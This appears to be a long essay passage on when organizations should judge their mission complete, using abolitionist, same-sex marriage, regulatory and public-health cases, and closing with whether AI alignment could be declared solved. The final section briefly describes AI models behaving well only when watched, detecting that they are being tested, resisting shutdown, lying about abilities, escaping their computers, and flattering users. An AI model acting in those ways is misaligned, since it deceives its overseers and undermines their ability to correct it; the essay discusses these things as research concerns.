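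Samuel May, one of Garrison's allies, had accused Douglass of inconsistency. The night before, Douglass had said he worried that a new charity, the American Freedmen's Aid Union, might outlive its usefulness, and now he wanted to prolong a 32-year-old society. But Douglass had a reason to treat the two groups differently. According to *What It Means to Be American*, he thought that relief for former slaves was patronizing and distracted from their rights.

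The majority could also answer the suspicion that they had invented a new goal to keep the society alive. The society had pledged itself to equal rights at its founding. Douglass had already argued during the war, in a speech that Teaching American History reprints, that its work would not end with emancipation.

### The vote and the five years after it

The members rejected Garrison's resolution by 118 votes to 48. They then offered him another term as president, to tumultuous applause, according to The Liberator Files' *Continued record of AASS meeting*. He declined, and Phillips took his place. Johnson resigned as editor of the society's newspaper because he could not represent Phillips's views. In a letter to Samuel May, Johnson complained of a takeover by "revolutionists".

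Garrison tried again in January 1866, when ratification was complete, by asking the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society to disband. Phillips defeated him there too, according to Osborne's *In Boston, the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society rejects a proposal to disband*.

Phillips won, but Stewart (2000), in *Phillips, Wendell*, describes the national society he took over as "much depleted" because Garrison and his supporters had retired from it. A board that continues after such a split keeps the name and the programme but may lose many of the people whose experience was the reason for continuing.

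Phillips put nearly all his energy into Black equality until 1870, when the states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred them from denying anyone the vote because of race. The society's executive committee decided that this made it obsolete. On April 9, 1870, its members met in New York and voted almost unanimously to disband. The *New York Herald* compared the party to an Irish wake. Lavinia Goodell, who was there, told her parents that nearly all the old Garrisonians had spoken except Garrison, who had "dried up" some years earlier. Her letter appears in *There is going to be a big time here in N.Y.*

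The majority of 1865 closed their organization once they got the result that Douglass had told them would count as finishing. This is good evidence that they had not simply wanted to keep it going.

### What happened to the freed people

Garrison was wrong that the work was finished in May 1865, and Douglass's prediction came true within months. In November 1865 Mississippi passed laws that let officials arrest Black people without jobs as vagrants and hire out those who could not pay the fine. Other southern states passed similar laws. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and then the Fourteenth Amendment, which made the freed people citizens and promised them equal protection of the laws.

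It is harder to say whether the society was needed. Republicans in Congress had the votes to pass these measures, and many of them wanted Black voters in the South for their own reasons. Phillips's speeches probably helped make Black suffrage respectable in the North, but he could have given them without the society's support.

The evidence is better on Garrison's hope that larger organizations would finish the job. In July 1865 several abolitionists helped to launch a weekly magazine, the *Nation*, partly to support equal rights for Black Americans. McPherson (1968) reports in *Many Abolitionists Fought on After the Civil War* that Garrison endorsed it as the *Liberator*'s successor and that one of his sons became its assistant editor. But the editor, Edwin Godkin, had never been an abolitionist, and by the early 1870s he was attacking the southern governments that Black voters had helped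 to elect. Garrison complained to his son in 1874 about the magazine's "evident contempt for the colored race." In 1876 the magazine called Reconstruction, the postwar effort to remake the South, a failure.

Garrison's son replied that his father saw a race issue in everything southern. The son had also told the family that, since the freed people's rights were "now constitutionally assured", it would do no harm if they took a smaller part in politics. His father's reasoning in 1865 had been very similar, though he relied on the Thirteenth Amendment and his son on a later one.

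The society had made the same mistake when it disbanded. In 1865 Douglass had warned that constitutional promises meant little in South Carolina, where whites had ignored them for years. The Fifteenth Amendment was another constitutional promise, yet in *A Reform Absolutely Complete*, in 1870, Douglass rejoiced at how thorough the victory was, though he said he sometimes trembled at what the future might hold.

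By Phillips's standard of "beyond peril", the society closed far too early. In 1877 President Hayes withdrew the last federal troops who were protecting Republican governments in the South. From 1890 southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and similar measures to take the vote away from Black men without mentioning race. In Louisiana, according to the historian C. Vann Woodward, the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

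Garrison eventually changed his mind. A few years after the war he called whatever evil remained "comparatively trivial", but shortly before his death in 1879 he wrote to Phillips that "the old anti-slavery issue is still the paramount issue before the country."

A surviving society might not have been able to do much about it. McPherson studied about 125 white abolitionists and their descendants, and found that 40 to 45 percent of the former abolitionists still alive accepted the troop withdrawal. The society would therefore have split again, while the *New York Times* told its leaders that most Republicans had outgrown them.

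Still, more than half of the old abolitionists wanted the government to enforce the amendments, but by then they had no national society through which to demand it. In 1874 Vice-President Henry Wilson told Garrison that the veterans "must call the battle roll anew", a task made harder by the closing of the society. Some of them and their descendants later helped to build the movement that founded the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in 1909 and 1910, nearly forty years after the society closed.

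### Freedom to Marry

Evan Wolfson, a lawyer, started Freedom to Marry in 2003 to win marriage for same-sex couples throughout the United States. The Supreme Court granted it on June 26, 2015. That day Wolfson described the group as a campaign built to reach "a specific big goal" (Associations Now, 2015). The group soon began to close, which Wolfson told a reporter had been the tentative plan for months (WEAA, 2015).

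The campaign for same-sex marriage could finish its goal because marriage is itself a legal status. Once a couple has a licence from the county clerk and has held the ceremony, they have what the campaign set out to win. Freedom from slavery depended on much more than legal status, including whether a former slave could testify, own a gun, change employers or vote. Same-sex couples could also defend the ruling themselves because they could already vote and sue, while the people freed by 1865 mostly could not.

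Some people thought Wolfson was leaving too soon. According to Reason, a sociologist pointed to school desegregation, which resistant southern states put off for years after the Supreme Court ruled against them. In the 1963–64 school year, almost a decade after that ruling, only about one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. But the marriage ruling only required clerks to give same-sex couples a form they already issued to others, whereas desegregation required hostile officials to reorganize whole districts. A few clerks refused, including Kim Davis of Kentucky. She went to jail for several days in September 2015, and her deputies began issuing the licences while she was there.

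Another sociologist, Doug McAdam, compared the group with the March of Dimes, but Wolfson would not take up a new cause. He left others to handle the coming disputes over whether bakers could refuse to make cakes for same-sex weddings.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2015) reported that by October 2015 Freedom to Marry had closed its Washington office, stopped taking online donations, and begun to let staff go. Other gay-rights groups hired some of them. The remaining staff spent the last months recording what they had learned. According to Dallas Voice, they built a website of lessons and materials for other movements, gave the group's archives to Yale University, and worked on an oral history with the University of California, Berkeley. A film company was also making a documentary about the campaign. Freedom to Marry closed at the end of February 2016, eight months after the ruling.

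The Advocate (2015) reported that a second group, the American Foundation for Equal Rights, was also closing. It had started with a lawsuit against Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage. After that ban fell in 2013, the foundation joined a case against Virginia's. This shift was a small instance of goal succession, and it ended when the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans.

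Organizations with wider aims still had plenty of work. In 2015 most states had no law against firing someone for being gay. The American Civil Liberties Union helped bring the cases in which the Supreme Court decided in 2020 that federal law already forbade such firings. In 2017 the National Center for Lesbian Rights won a case for two Arkansas couples after the state refused to put both spouses on a child's birth certificate.

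Other groups also took over defending the original victory. In 2022 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court should reconsider its marriage ruling. The Human Rights Campaign and others lobbied for a law to protect existing marriages, and Congress passed one that December. It requires states to recognize same-sex marriages performed in other states, but it would not require them to perform such marriages if the Court overturned its ruling. In November 2025 the Court declined to hear an appeal in which Davis had asked it to overturn the ruling.

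Wolfson's decision therefore looks right, but it depended on the organizations around him. Garrison relied on his allies in the same way, but by the mid-1870s many of them had given up.

### Reading the founding statement

These cases suggest that a board whose members disagree should read what the founders wrote, ask which of their goals have been met, and then ask whether the remaining work needs this organization or another one.

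Freedom to Marry passes the test easily. Its statement had one part, which came true, and other groups were already working on what was left. For the Anti-Slavery Society in 1865, the test mostly supports Phillips. Article II was about to be fulfilled, but progress on Article III had barely begun. The last question was harder to answer, but the existing alternatives were poor. The relief societies offered schools and clothing, and the Republican party was still divided over Black suffrage. By the same test, the society should have kept going in 1870, or at least named a successor, because public prejudice plainly remained.

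The test is useful because the founders wrote the goal before anyone's job depended on whether it had been reached. It makes it harder for tired leaders to shrink the goal until they have reached it, or for anxious ones to expand it. It also lets members argue about evidence rather than loyalty. May and Douglass could have compared the laws of each southern state with Article III, instead of arguing over whether Douglass had contradicted himself.

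Consulting the founding text works badly when the text is vague. "Removing public prejudice" has no obvious endpoint, so a strict reader of Article III could have kept the society open to this day. Phillips and Douglass avoided this by treating the vote as the endpoint, but the founders had not specified that. A charter that commits an institute to "solving AI alignment" would leave its board with the same difficulty, since researchers disagree about what would count as a solution.

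The test doesn't work when the text was written to fit anything, as when O'Connor called his foundation a "flexible force" in 1958. The board then has to look at the problem itself to judge whether the goal has been reached.

Founding statements can also be wrong about how the problem will end. The founders of 1833 thought Congress had no right to interfere with slavery in the states, and they promised never to support slaves who used force to free themselves. Slavery ended through a war in which about 180,000 Black soldiers fought, followed by an amendment that Congress proposed. The members were right to keep the founders' goals and ignore their methods, but they could not tell from the text which parts to keep.

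An organization can also fulfill the promise in its founding text and still leave out people the founders had not thought about. The founders promised Black Americans the same privileges as others with the same qualifications. In 1870 that promise was met on paper for Black women's voting rights in nearly every state, because white women could not vote either. Lucretia Mott told the final meeting that she hoped to hear something about women's rights and land reform before it ended. Douglass assured the members that they could now work for women "upon a common platform". But the suffrage movement had split the year before, partly over whether to support an amendment that gave the vote only to men.

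## Whether organizations can judge their own obsolescence

Reading a founding statement only helps if the readers are willing to conclude that the organization's work is done. Most of them work for the organization, sit on its board or benefit from it. The more common worry is that insiders will never reach that conclusion, though the Anti-Slavery Society's members did in 1870, probably too soon.

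### Why insiders favour carrying on

The most obvious reason is jobs, as Michels noticed among party officials.

Civil servants may overestimate how much they would lose if their agency closed. Libgober (2020), in *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability*, used about 200 million federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to follow the staff of agencies that Congress abolished after complaints of failure. They usually did no worse in pay or job security than similar employees elsewhere in the government, and many moved to another agency. Staff at a small charity have more reason to fear closure, because the charity has nowhere else to send them.

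Unpaid trustees also resist closing, even though they have no salaries to protect. They resist because organizations recruit trustees who care about the cause, and because a seat on a respected board brings invitations and standing that they would lose if the organization closed.

Expertise can also mislead people who are entirely honest. Someone who has spent fifteen years on a problem knows of unsolved parts that outsiders don't know about, and can describe real harm that more work would prevent. They are usually right that useful work remains, but the board needs to know whether that work is worth more than other uses of the same money and people, and fifteen years on one problem teaches someone very little about the others.

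Beneficiaries have their own reasons to want an organization to continue. A polio patient who relied on the foundation to pay hospital bills would lose that help if it closed, even if nobody caught polio again.

Staff turnover can also make an organization more united in believing its problem is urgent, even if nobody is biased. Suppose that four of an institute's ten researchers come to think its problem is solved. They have the least reason to stay, so they take other jobs, and the director replaces them with applicants who believe in the work, since few others would apply. A year later all ten researchers think the problem is urgent, although the six who stayed have learned nothing new about it. An outsider who asks the staff may take their unanimity as strong evidence, but it is mostly the result of the doubters leaving.

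Something like this happened to the Anti-Slavery Society after Garrison and his supporters withdrew. The remaining members still closed it in 1870, so the effect can be overcome, at least when members are waiting for a definite result.

### The Townsend clubs

Francis Townsend, a retired California doctor, proposed in 1933 that the government pay $200 a month to every retired American over 60, provided they spent it within the month. The clubs supporting his plan had about two million members at their peak a few years later. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, which provided much smaller pensions.

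In 1955, the sociologist Sheldon Messinger studied the Townsend movement to see how an organization adapts when the movement behind it has lost momentum. He found that the leaders had become more concerned with keeping the organization going than with the pension plan, a shift called goal displacement, and that headquarters sold vitamins to the members.

Townsend and a few associates controlled the national organization, and ordinary members could not vote to close it. They could only stop paying, and most did. This shrank the movement but did not end it.

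The clubs' survival is weaker evidence of obsolescence than it seems, because the first monthly Social Security pensions, in 1940, averaged about $22 and many old people were still poor. The sociologist Edwin Amenta argues that the clubs helped keep pressure on Congress to improve pensions. Townsend's plan for ending the Depression had become irrelevant, but a campaign for better pensions still had a purpose. The vitamin sales are better evidence of displacement, because they did nothing to improve pensions.

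### The tea board

In 1897 Congress passed a law to keep bad tea out of the country. It set up a board of seven tea experts, which met once a year to choose standard samples for each kind of tea. Federal examiners compared every shipment with the samples, partly by brewing and tasting it, and an importer could not take delivery until an examiner approved it.

Later food laws made most of this unnecessary. According to the House Committee on Commerce's *Federal Tea Tasters Repeal Act of 1996* (1996), tea was the only drink for which the government had to inspect every shipment. Coffee, and even instant tea, were imported under the general law against contaminated or mislabelled food. The tea law also enforced quality standards, but the committee did not think the government needed to.

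The board probably lasted 99 years because hardly anyone had a strong reason to get rid of it. Its members' self-interest cannot explain its survival, since under the 1897 law they served for one year at a time and earned $50. The programme was so obscure that customs officers kept charging importers 3.5 cents per hundred pounds after Congress raised the fee to 10 cents in 1993, because someone had forgotten to update the tariff schedule. Importers of good tea probably also liked a rule that kept out cheap competitors.

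Only Congress could end the programme, and President Nixon had asked it to as early as 1970. Congress first banned spending on the board in the 1996 budget. But the 1897 law still required the Food and Drug Administration to set tea standards, so the agency had to ask the public how to do this without its experts. Congress repealed the law in April 1996, after a congressional committee approved the repeal by voice vote without a hearing.

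### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares, is a good example of a public body whose own people helped to end it.

One of its former chairmen, Alan Boyd, came to think that this kind of regulation was outliving its usefulness. When he was drafting the bill to create the Department of Transportation in 1966, he included a plan to phase out the powers of the board and two similar regulators. Shane, in *The New DOT Takes on Transportation Regulatory Policy*, recalls that President Johnson removed the plan because he thought it would sink the bill. Boyd became the first head of the new department and sent its lawyers and economists to argue for looser rules before the regulators. They took part in 72 cases in three years, 29 of them at the board.

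In 1975 a special group of the board's own staff agreed with him and recommended that the board give up its control of routes and fares over the next few years. The group had unusually clear evidence of what would happen without the board, because airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and charged much less.

Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist, became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in June 1977 and began loosening its rules. He brought his own managing director and warned each division chief that he might want somebody else in the job. In the Miller Center's *Interview with Alfred E. Kahn* (2006), recorded in 1981, he says that when a lawyer told him he couldn't do something, he "got a new lawyer". Kahn had a career to return to, so he did not need the board to last.

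Still, only Congress could close the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Airline Deregulation Act, which President Carter signed on October 24, 1978, took away the board's powers in stages. Its control over who could enter the market ended in 1981 and its control over fares ended later. The board was to close at the end of 1984.

The board had six years' notice of its closure, but GAO's *Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980) warned that the board was still responsible for enforcing parts of many other laws, and that Congress would have to transfer those duties. Congress did so in October 1984, less than three months before the deadline, and the board closed on time. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Civil Aeronautics Board*, the Justice Department took over airline mergers, the Postal Service took over payments for carrying mail, and the Department of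 Transportation took over everything else, including a programme to keep flights going to small towns.

This case shows that insiders can recognize obsolescence, but the organization was not left to judge itself. Boyd had already left the board when he proposed phasing out its powers, Kahn came from outside, and Congress chose the date.

### How often public bodies close

People remember these three cases because they are unusual. Political scientists have counted how often public bodies end, and their results seem to conflict.

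*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) found that most federal bodies from 1923 still existed in 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed agencies created after the Second World War and found that most no longer existed. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) did the same for agencies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. *Organizational Demography* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed studies from several countries.

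| Study | Bodies counted | Period | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 bodies in executive departments that existed in 1923 | 1923 to 1973 | 15 percent (27) |
| Lewis | 426 agencies created from 1946 on | 1946 to 1997 | 59 percent (251) |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 bodies created from 1933 to 1936 | To 2007 | 75 percent (47) |
| Kuipers and colleagues | Average across several studies | Varies | 54 percent, or about 1.5 percent a year |

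Lewis gives his own result as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent.

Most of the difference between Kaufman's and Lewis's findings comes from when they started counting. Kaufman began with agencies that had survived until 1923, some since the 1790s. He also missed any that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis followed each agency from its creation, so he included those that closed soon after they were created.

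A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a government creates ten agencies a year, of which five close after exactly five years and five never close. After fifty years it has 250 permanent agencies and 25 short-lived ones. A researcher who lists all 275 and returns fifty years later will correctly find that only 25 of them, or 9 percent, have closed. A researcher who instead follows every agency from its creation will find, also correctly, that half of them close.

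Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that an agency's risk of termination peaked about five years after its creation. Of the 63 New Deal bodies, 54 percent lasted no more than 12 years, but nearly a third lasted at least 50.

Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may be safer than independent ones. Researchers disagree about what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff continued some of the same work. By that standard, the Interstate Commerce Commission ended in 1995, although a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining functions. Some researchers count even a name change as a kind of termination, such as the Dutch government's renaming of its air traffic control agency in 1998.

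These studies can't be used to determine how many agencies outlived their problem. The Social Security Administration, for example, is one of the New Deal survivors, but the problem of supporting people in old age remains. To identify the obsolete agencies, researchers would have to judge the state of each agency's problem separately, which is much harder than looking up dates in a government manual.

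Closure is also poor evidence that an agency has finished its job. Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk was about two and a half times as high in wartime as in peacetime, because presidents reorganize the government during wars. Neither a change of party nor a war has much to do with whether the agency's problem has gone away.

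In these data, the New Deal's relief agencies come closest to closing after success. They lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the others. Of the New Deal bodies that ended, 83 percent did so while Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress, so their opponents were mostly not responsible. The Depression was over and people had found work. But the study also counts mergers as endings, so some of these bodies may have continued inside others.

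Researchers have asked people from closed nonprofits why their organizations shut down. Mark Hager and colleagues studied closed charities in Minneapolis and St. Paul in the 1990s, and Juan Fernandez later studied dissolved associations in Spain. Some people in both studies said their organization had completed its mission, but the reasons also included money trouble and the loss of key people. I would treat the reports of completed missions with some caution, because it is nicer to say that a charity finished its work than that it ran out of money, and often both are partly true.

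### Closing too early

The pressures that keep a rich organization open can push a poor one to close. A tired board that cannot pay its staff next year will find it comforting to believe that the main job is done. Garrison was worn out when he proposed closing the Anti-Slavery Society. Donors also tire of a cause before the need ends, as the polio foundation's patients found when their hospital bills went unpaid.

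A board could test its judgment by imagining its finances reversed. If it plans to continue, it could ask whether it would raise the money for this work from scratch today. If it plans to close, it could ask whether it would still do so if it were offered five more years of funding. Neither question settles the matter, since lack of money can be a good reason to close, but both help the board assess the problem separately from its own finances.

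Opponents can also declare an organization obsolete because they want it gone. Libgober describes the Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from American defence contractors. Between 1951 and 1977 it returned about $1 billion to taxpayers and cost about $100 million to run. By the early 1970s it was short of staff, had a backlog of $152 billion in unexamined sales, and mostly pursued smaller contractors. Goodwin Chase, a member who had publicly criticized these failings, became chairman under President Carter, and the board recovered noticeably more money in 1977 and 1978.

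By then Congress had failed to renew the board's authority, and in 1979 it let the funding run out. Opponents argued that times had changed, because some 45,000 government employees now reviewed defence contracts in advance, and said they were only "mothballing" the board until the next war. Supporters answered that the country was spending more on defence than it had in the 1940s or 1950s.

Each side had a reasonable argument but very little data. But the defence industry had lobbied against the board, and some people at the time thought Congress closed it because it was becoming effective.

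### Deadlines, reviews and funders

When an agency has a legal deadline, its supporters need a majority in Congress to keep it open, and the Renegotiation Board's supporters couldn't get one. If there is no deadline, opponents need a majority to close the agency, which is why the tea board lasted so long. In either case, no one has to find out whether the problem still exists.

Deadlines seem to shorten organizations' lives, though by less than their supporters might hope. New Deal bodies with a closing date in their founding terms lasted about 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the rest. Only 11 bodies had such a date, and Congress could always extend it. The deadline for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, was more effective because Congress removed the board's main powers first, leaving less to defend when the deadline arrived.

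Deadlines for closing an organization are best used where a mistake would be easy to reverse. If a government disbands a panel of tea tasters and the tea gets worse, it can appoint another panel within a year. Rebuilding a team that has spent decades learning to maintain nuclear weapons would take much longer, so the government should want strong evidence before letting such a team close on a set date.

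Outside reviewers can look at the problem itself, but they often lack the power to act on their findings. Boyd's lawyers had good evidence but no authority over the airline board, so they had to persuade it case by case, and Congress took another decade to change the law. In 1995 the Galvin task force told the American government that its laboratory system was too large, but the system's size changed little as a result. Reviewers from the same field may also share the belief that its work is essential, while complete outsiders may overlook duties that somebody will have to take over.

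Funders have more power, since they can stop paying. But cutting off the money does not cancel a legal duty, as the tea board showed, or a promise to patients. A shortage of money also does not single out useless organizations. Carpenter and Lewis found that federal agencies were less likely to close when the deficit was high, which fits their theory that governments delay closures because closing an agency costs money. And a foundation officer who has backed a cause for ten years may be nearly as attached to it as the grantees are.

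A nonprofit usually has no legislature above it, so the decision to close normally stays with its own board. The board can still choose outside reviewers before the question becomes urgent and promise to publish their conclusions. The reviewers should talk to people who have left, especially those who left because they thought the work was finished. At the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1966, for example, reviewers could have talked to Alan Boyd, who had already left.

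## How anyone would know that AI alignment was solved

Outside reviewers can help a board only if they have a way to tell whether its problem is over. Health officials found ways to do this for polio and smallpox, and nearly all experts accepted the results. Alignment researchers have nothing similar. Some conclude from today's AI models that the problem is mostly solved, while others studying the same models expect later ones to kill everyone.

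### The polio trial

The polio foundation had paid for Jonas Salk's research, so its staff were badly placed to announce whether his vaccine worked. It gave the job to Thomas Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of Michigan. *The Day Polio Began Losing Its Grip on America* (Markel, 2013) reports that Francis set three conditions. The trial had to include a placebo group at least as large as the vaccine group, neither families nor doctors could know which injection a child had received, and the foundation could not interfere. Francis had once taught Salk, so he was not a complete outsider, but these conditions left him little room to favour anybody.

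The foundation first planned to vaccinate second-graders and compare them with unvaccinated first- and third-graders. Some health departments refused to use this design. Meier explains in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* that mild polio is hard to tell from other illnesses. A doctor who knew that a feverish child had received the vaccine might lean toward a different diagnosis, and nobody could work out how often this had happened. In the end, roughly half the areas used a placebo and the rest followed the foundation's plan.

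Polio was also so rare that a small trial could give a misleading result. At the usual rate of about 50 cases per 100,000 people, there would be about 20 cases among 40,000 unvaccinated children and about 10 among 40,000 children given a vaccine that was half effective. Chance could explain that difference, so the trial covered 1,829,916 children.

In the placebo areas, the vials carried only code numbers, and Francis's centre held the key to them. When a doctor reported a suspected case, a physical therapist tested the child's muscles twice, several weeks apart, and a laboratory looked for the virus. Francis's staff settled each diagnosis before they learned what the child had received. The figures below come from Francis's report, *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial* (1955).

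| Group | Children | Paralytic cases | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas, full course of vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Placebo areas, full course of placebo | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Placebo areas, did not take part or dropped out | 338,778 | 121 | 36 |
| Other areas, vaccinated second-graders | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
| Other areas, first- and third-graders | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |

Francis estimated from the first two rows that the vaccine was 72 percent effective against paralytic polio. The third row shows why he needed the placebo. Children whose parents had declined caught polio less often than children who received salt water, probably because poorer families were less likely to volunteer and their children had more often picked up immunity in infancy. Comparing vaccinated children with those whose parents had declined would have made the vaccine look only about 54 percent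 effective, and Francis had ruled out that comparison before anyone counted the cases.

Markel writes that 650,000 children received the vaccine and 1.18 million a placebo. Those totals match Francis's tables only if 650,000 is the number of children injected with either vaccine or placebo, and 1.18 million is the number who had no injection.

Salk disliked the verdict. He told the audience at the announcement that a newer version of his vaccine might be 100 percent effective, and Francis told him backstage that he was in no position to claim that.

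The verdict applied only to the vaccine that children received in 1954. Soon after the general release, doctors found that a few new lots had given people polio, and distribution stopped for several months while officials reviewed the manufacturing process.

### Certifying the end of smallpox

Whereas Francis had to judge a remedy, the World Health Organization (WHO) had to show that smallpox no longer existed anywhere, although nobody can examine every person on Earth. The fullest account is *Smallpox and its Eradication*, by Frank Fenner, D. A. Henderson and colleagues. They were hardly neutral, since Fenner chaired the commission that certified the eradication and Henderson had led the eradication programme.

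*The Certification of Eradication* says that a country had to go at least two years without a smallpox case while its health workers actively searched for one. It calls the number arbitrary, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, searchers found outbreaks between 10 and 34 weeks after they thought transmission had ended, and never later. WHO's smallpox staff came to believe that one year would be enough in countries with a good search system, but they kept the two-year rule.

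The last natural case of smallpox appeared in Somalia on October 26, 1977. Health workers kept showing people pictures of the disease in schools and markets. They also looked for the scars it leaves, because a scarred toddler would have meant a recent infection. *Smallpox*, a later review, reports that 1977 surveys of 271,897 preschool children in India found no pockmarks. Worldwide, health workers collected 17,000 specimens.

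WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case of smallpox, and nobody ever collected it. India had used rewards earlier, when some health officers were hiding outbreaks because their superiors treated a new case as proof of careless vaccination and punished them. Once reports earned money, junior staff bypassed these officers and reported outbreaks themselves.

WHO's smallpox staff expected other scientists to distrust a verdict from people with a stake in the programme's success, so they arranged for international commissions to visit the countries at most risk. A total of 76 experts from 48 countries served on these commissions. Because they could not examine whole populations, the experts chose which villages to visit and judged whether the local search would have found a case if there had been one. A Global Commission reviewed their reports and concluded in December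 1979 that smallpox was gone, and the World Health Assembly agreed on May 8, 1980.

The commission was not fully independent either. WHO chose its members, the smallpox unit helped draft its final report, and Henderson attended its last meeting. But any doctor in the world who found one patient with smallpox could have proved the commission wrong.

Experts had agreed in 1971 on what would count as smallpox eradication. Their definition excluded cases that came from outside and did not spread far. When people in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox in 1978 in an outbreak associated with a university laboratory, the commission applied that exclusion. Without the definition, people could have argued for years about whether the waiting period had to start again.

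### Why alignment is harder to judge

The judgment that smallpox had been eradicated depended heavily on the biology of the virus. Infected people became visibly ill, animals did not carry it, and it died out unless it kept reaching new people, so two years without a known case was strong evidence that it was gone. Animals do carry yellow fever, and health officials gave up on eradicating it worldwide after they learned this in the 1930s.

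Nothing similar forces a misaligned AI system to reveal itself. If it behaves well whenever people are likely to be watching, it can keep a clean record indefinitely. Developers also replace their models every few months, so two years of monitoring would cover several different systems.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike calls automated auditing a very imperfect measure of alignment but the best available. Leike leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an automated audit, one AI system sets up a scenario, such as a shutdown that the model being tested can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get that model to misbehave. Another AI system scores what happens.

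The weak point of testing for alignment is that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Anthropic traced much of this ability in its Opus 4.5 model to one set of training data. After the company removed that data, the model identified situations as tests less often and also misbehaved less. This is reassuring, but outsiders could not have run the same check because they do not have the training data.

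There is also no agreed threshold for calling alignment solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. He assumed no further progress in alignment research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to about 7 percent, but only if governments cooperate and people invest heavily in safety. Greenblatt's estimate under favourable conditions is therefore about as high as Dalrymple's estimate with no further progress.

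Even if they agreed on the number, others would not accept it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match what people accept from nuclear reactors. By that standard, a 5 percent chance of extinction is far too high, even if Dalrymple's new estimate is better than his old one.

Alignment mostly lacks a separate judge as well. Much of the best evidence comes from companies that sell the models, and Leike says he cannot speak to test awareness in other companies' models. Salk was in a similar position when he promoted his newer vaccine.

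### Carlsmith's definition

A judge would also have to know what a solution looks like. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an unusually careful definition, with four requirements, in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025).

- Safety. People avoid a "loss of control", in which rogue AI systems end up as the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. A system has gone rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or trying to escape from the computers it runs on.
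- Benefits. People gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is far better than any human expert at nearly every intellectual task. They need only be able to use it to cure diseases, say. Whether they choose to is a separate matter.
- Creation. Somebody actually builds superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation. People become able to draw out those agents' main beneficial abilities safely, so that the agents perform as well as if they were trying their hardest to do the task in the desired way.

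Carlsmith distinguishes solving the alignment problem from two other ways of escaping failure. People "avoid" the problem if they don't build superintelligent agents, which he said was the situation when he wrote. They "handle" it if they build such agents and keep control of them, but can safely use them only for limited work such as mathematics.

Carlsmith's definition of a solution deliberately leaves out several stricter standards. A solution does not have to work for the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build, or add so little burden that even the most reckless developers cannot gain an advantage by ignoring it. It does not have to last forever, and the AI does not have to share all of its makers' values. He reasons that people with safe superintelligent help can use it to work on whatever remains.

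The definition is clear, but a board could not easily use it to decide when to close. Nobody can meet it until superintelligence exists, so the board would learn whether alignment had been solved only after the most dangerous step. Francis, by contrast, could test a vaccine on a few hundred thousand children before the whole country relied on it, and a flaw would have harmed only some of those children.

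Carlsmith also accepts that one developer could solve the problem while another, less careful one was already losing control. An institute that closed as soon as the first developer succeeded might leave just when people most needed independent advice.

### Whether anyone can solve it once

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* makes the broader objection that alignment, like raising children or managing recessions, is ongoing work with no final solution, because people and circumstances keep changing. The essay also raises the question of whom an AI system should be aligned with, since users, shareholders, voters and developers want different things. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered people too much, although many users had rated it highly.

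One reader replied that an automated system good enough at managing and negotiating would itself be the solution. That idea is coherent, but a board that waited for such a system would be using a much stricter standard than Carlsmith's.

A better reply is that a problem can need permanent upkeep without needing the organization that worked out how to deal with it. In the case of smallpox, the Global Commission made 19 recommendations for the years after eradication, and experts whom WHO convenes still inspect the two laboratories known to keep the virus. Yet people correctly say that smallpox has been eradicated.

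The question of whom to align AI with is harder to set aside. In Carlsmith's terms, an AI general has not gone rogue if it invades a neighbouring country because a dictator intended it to. An institute founded to make AI systems do what their designers intend could call that a success, but one founded to make AI benefit humanity could not.

### How near a solution is

Since nobody can yet test Carlsmith's definition directly, researchers argue about whether present methods will be good enough when somebody builds superintelligence.

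Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks they probably will. He had worked at the safety nonprofits Redwood Research and FAR.AI, and quit his job in December 2025 because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. The older worry was that developers would train a system by trial and error and it would end up with no understanding of what people valued. Today's language models instead learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, and they seem to pick up an understanding of good and bad from it.

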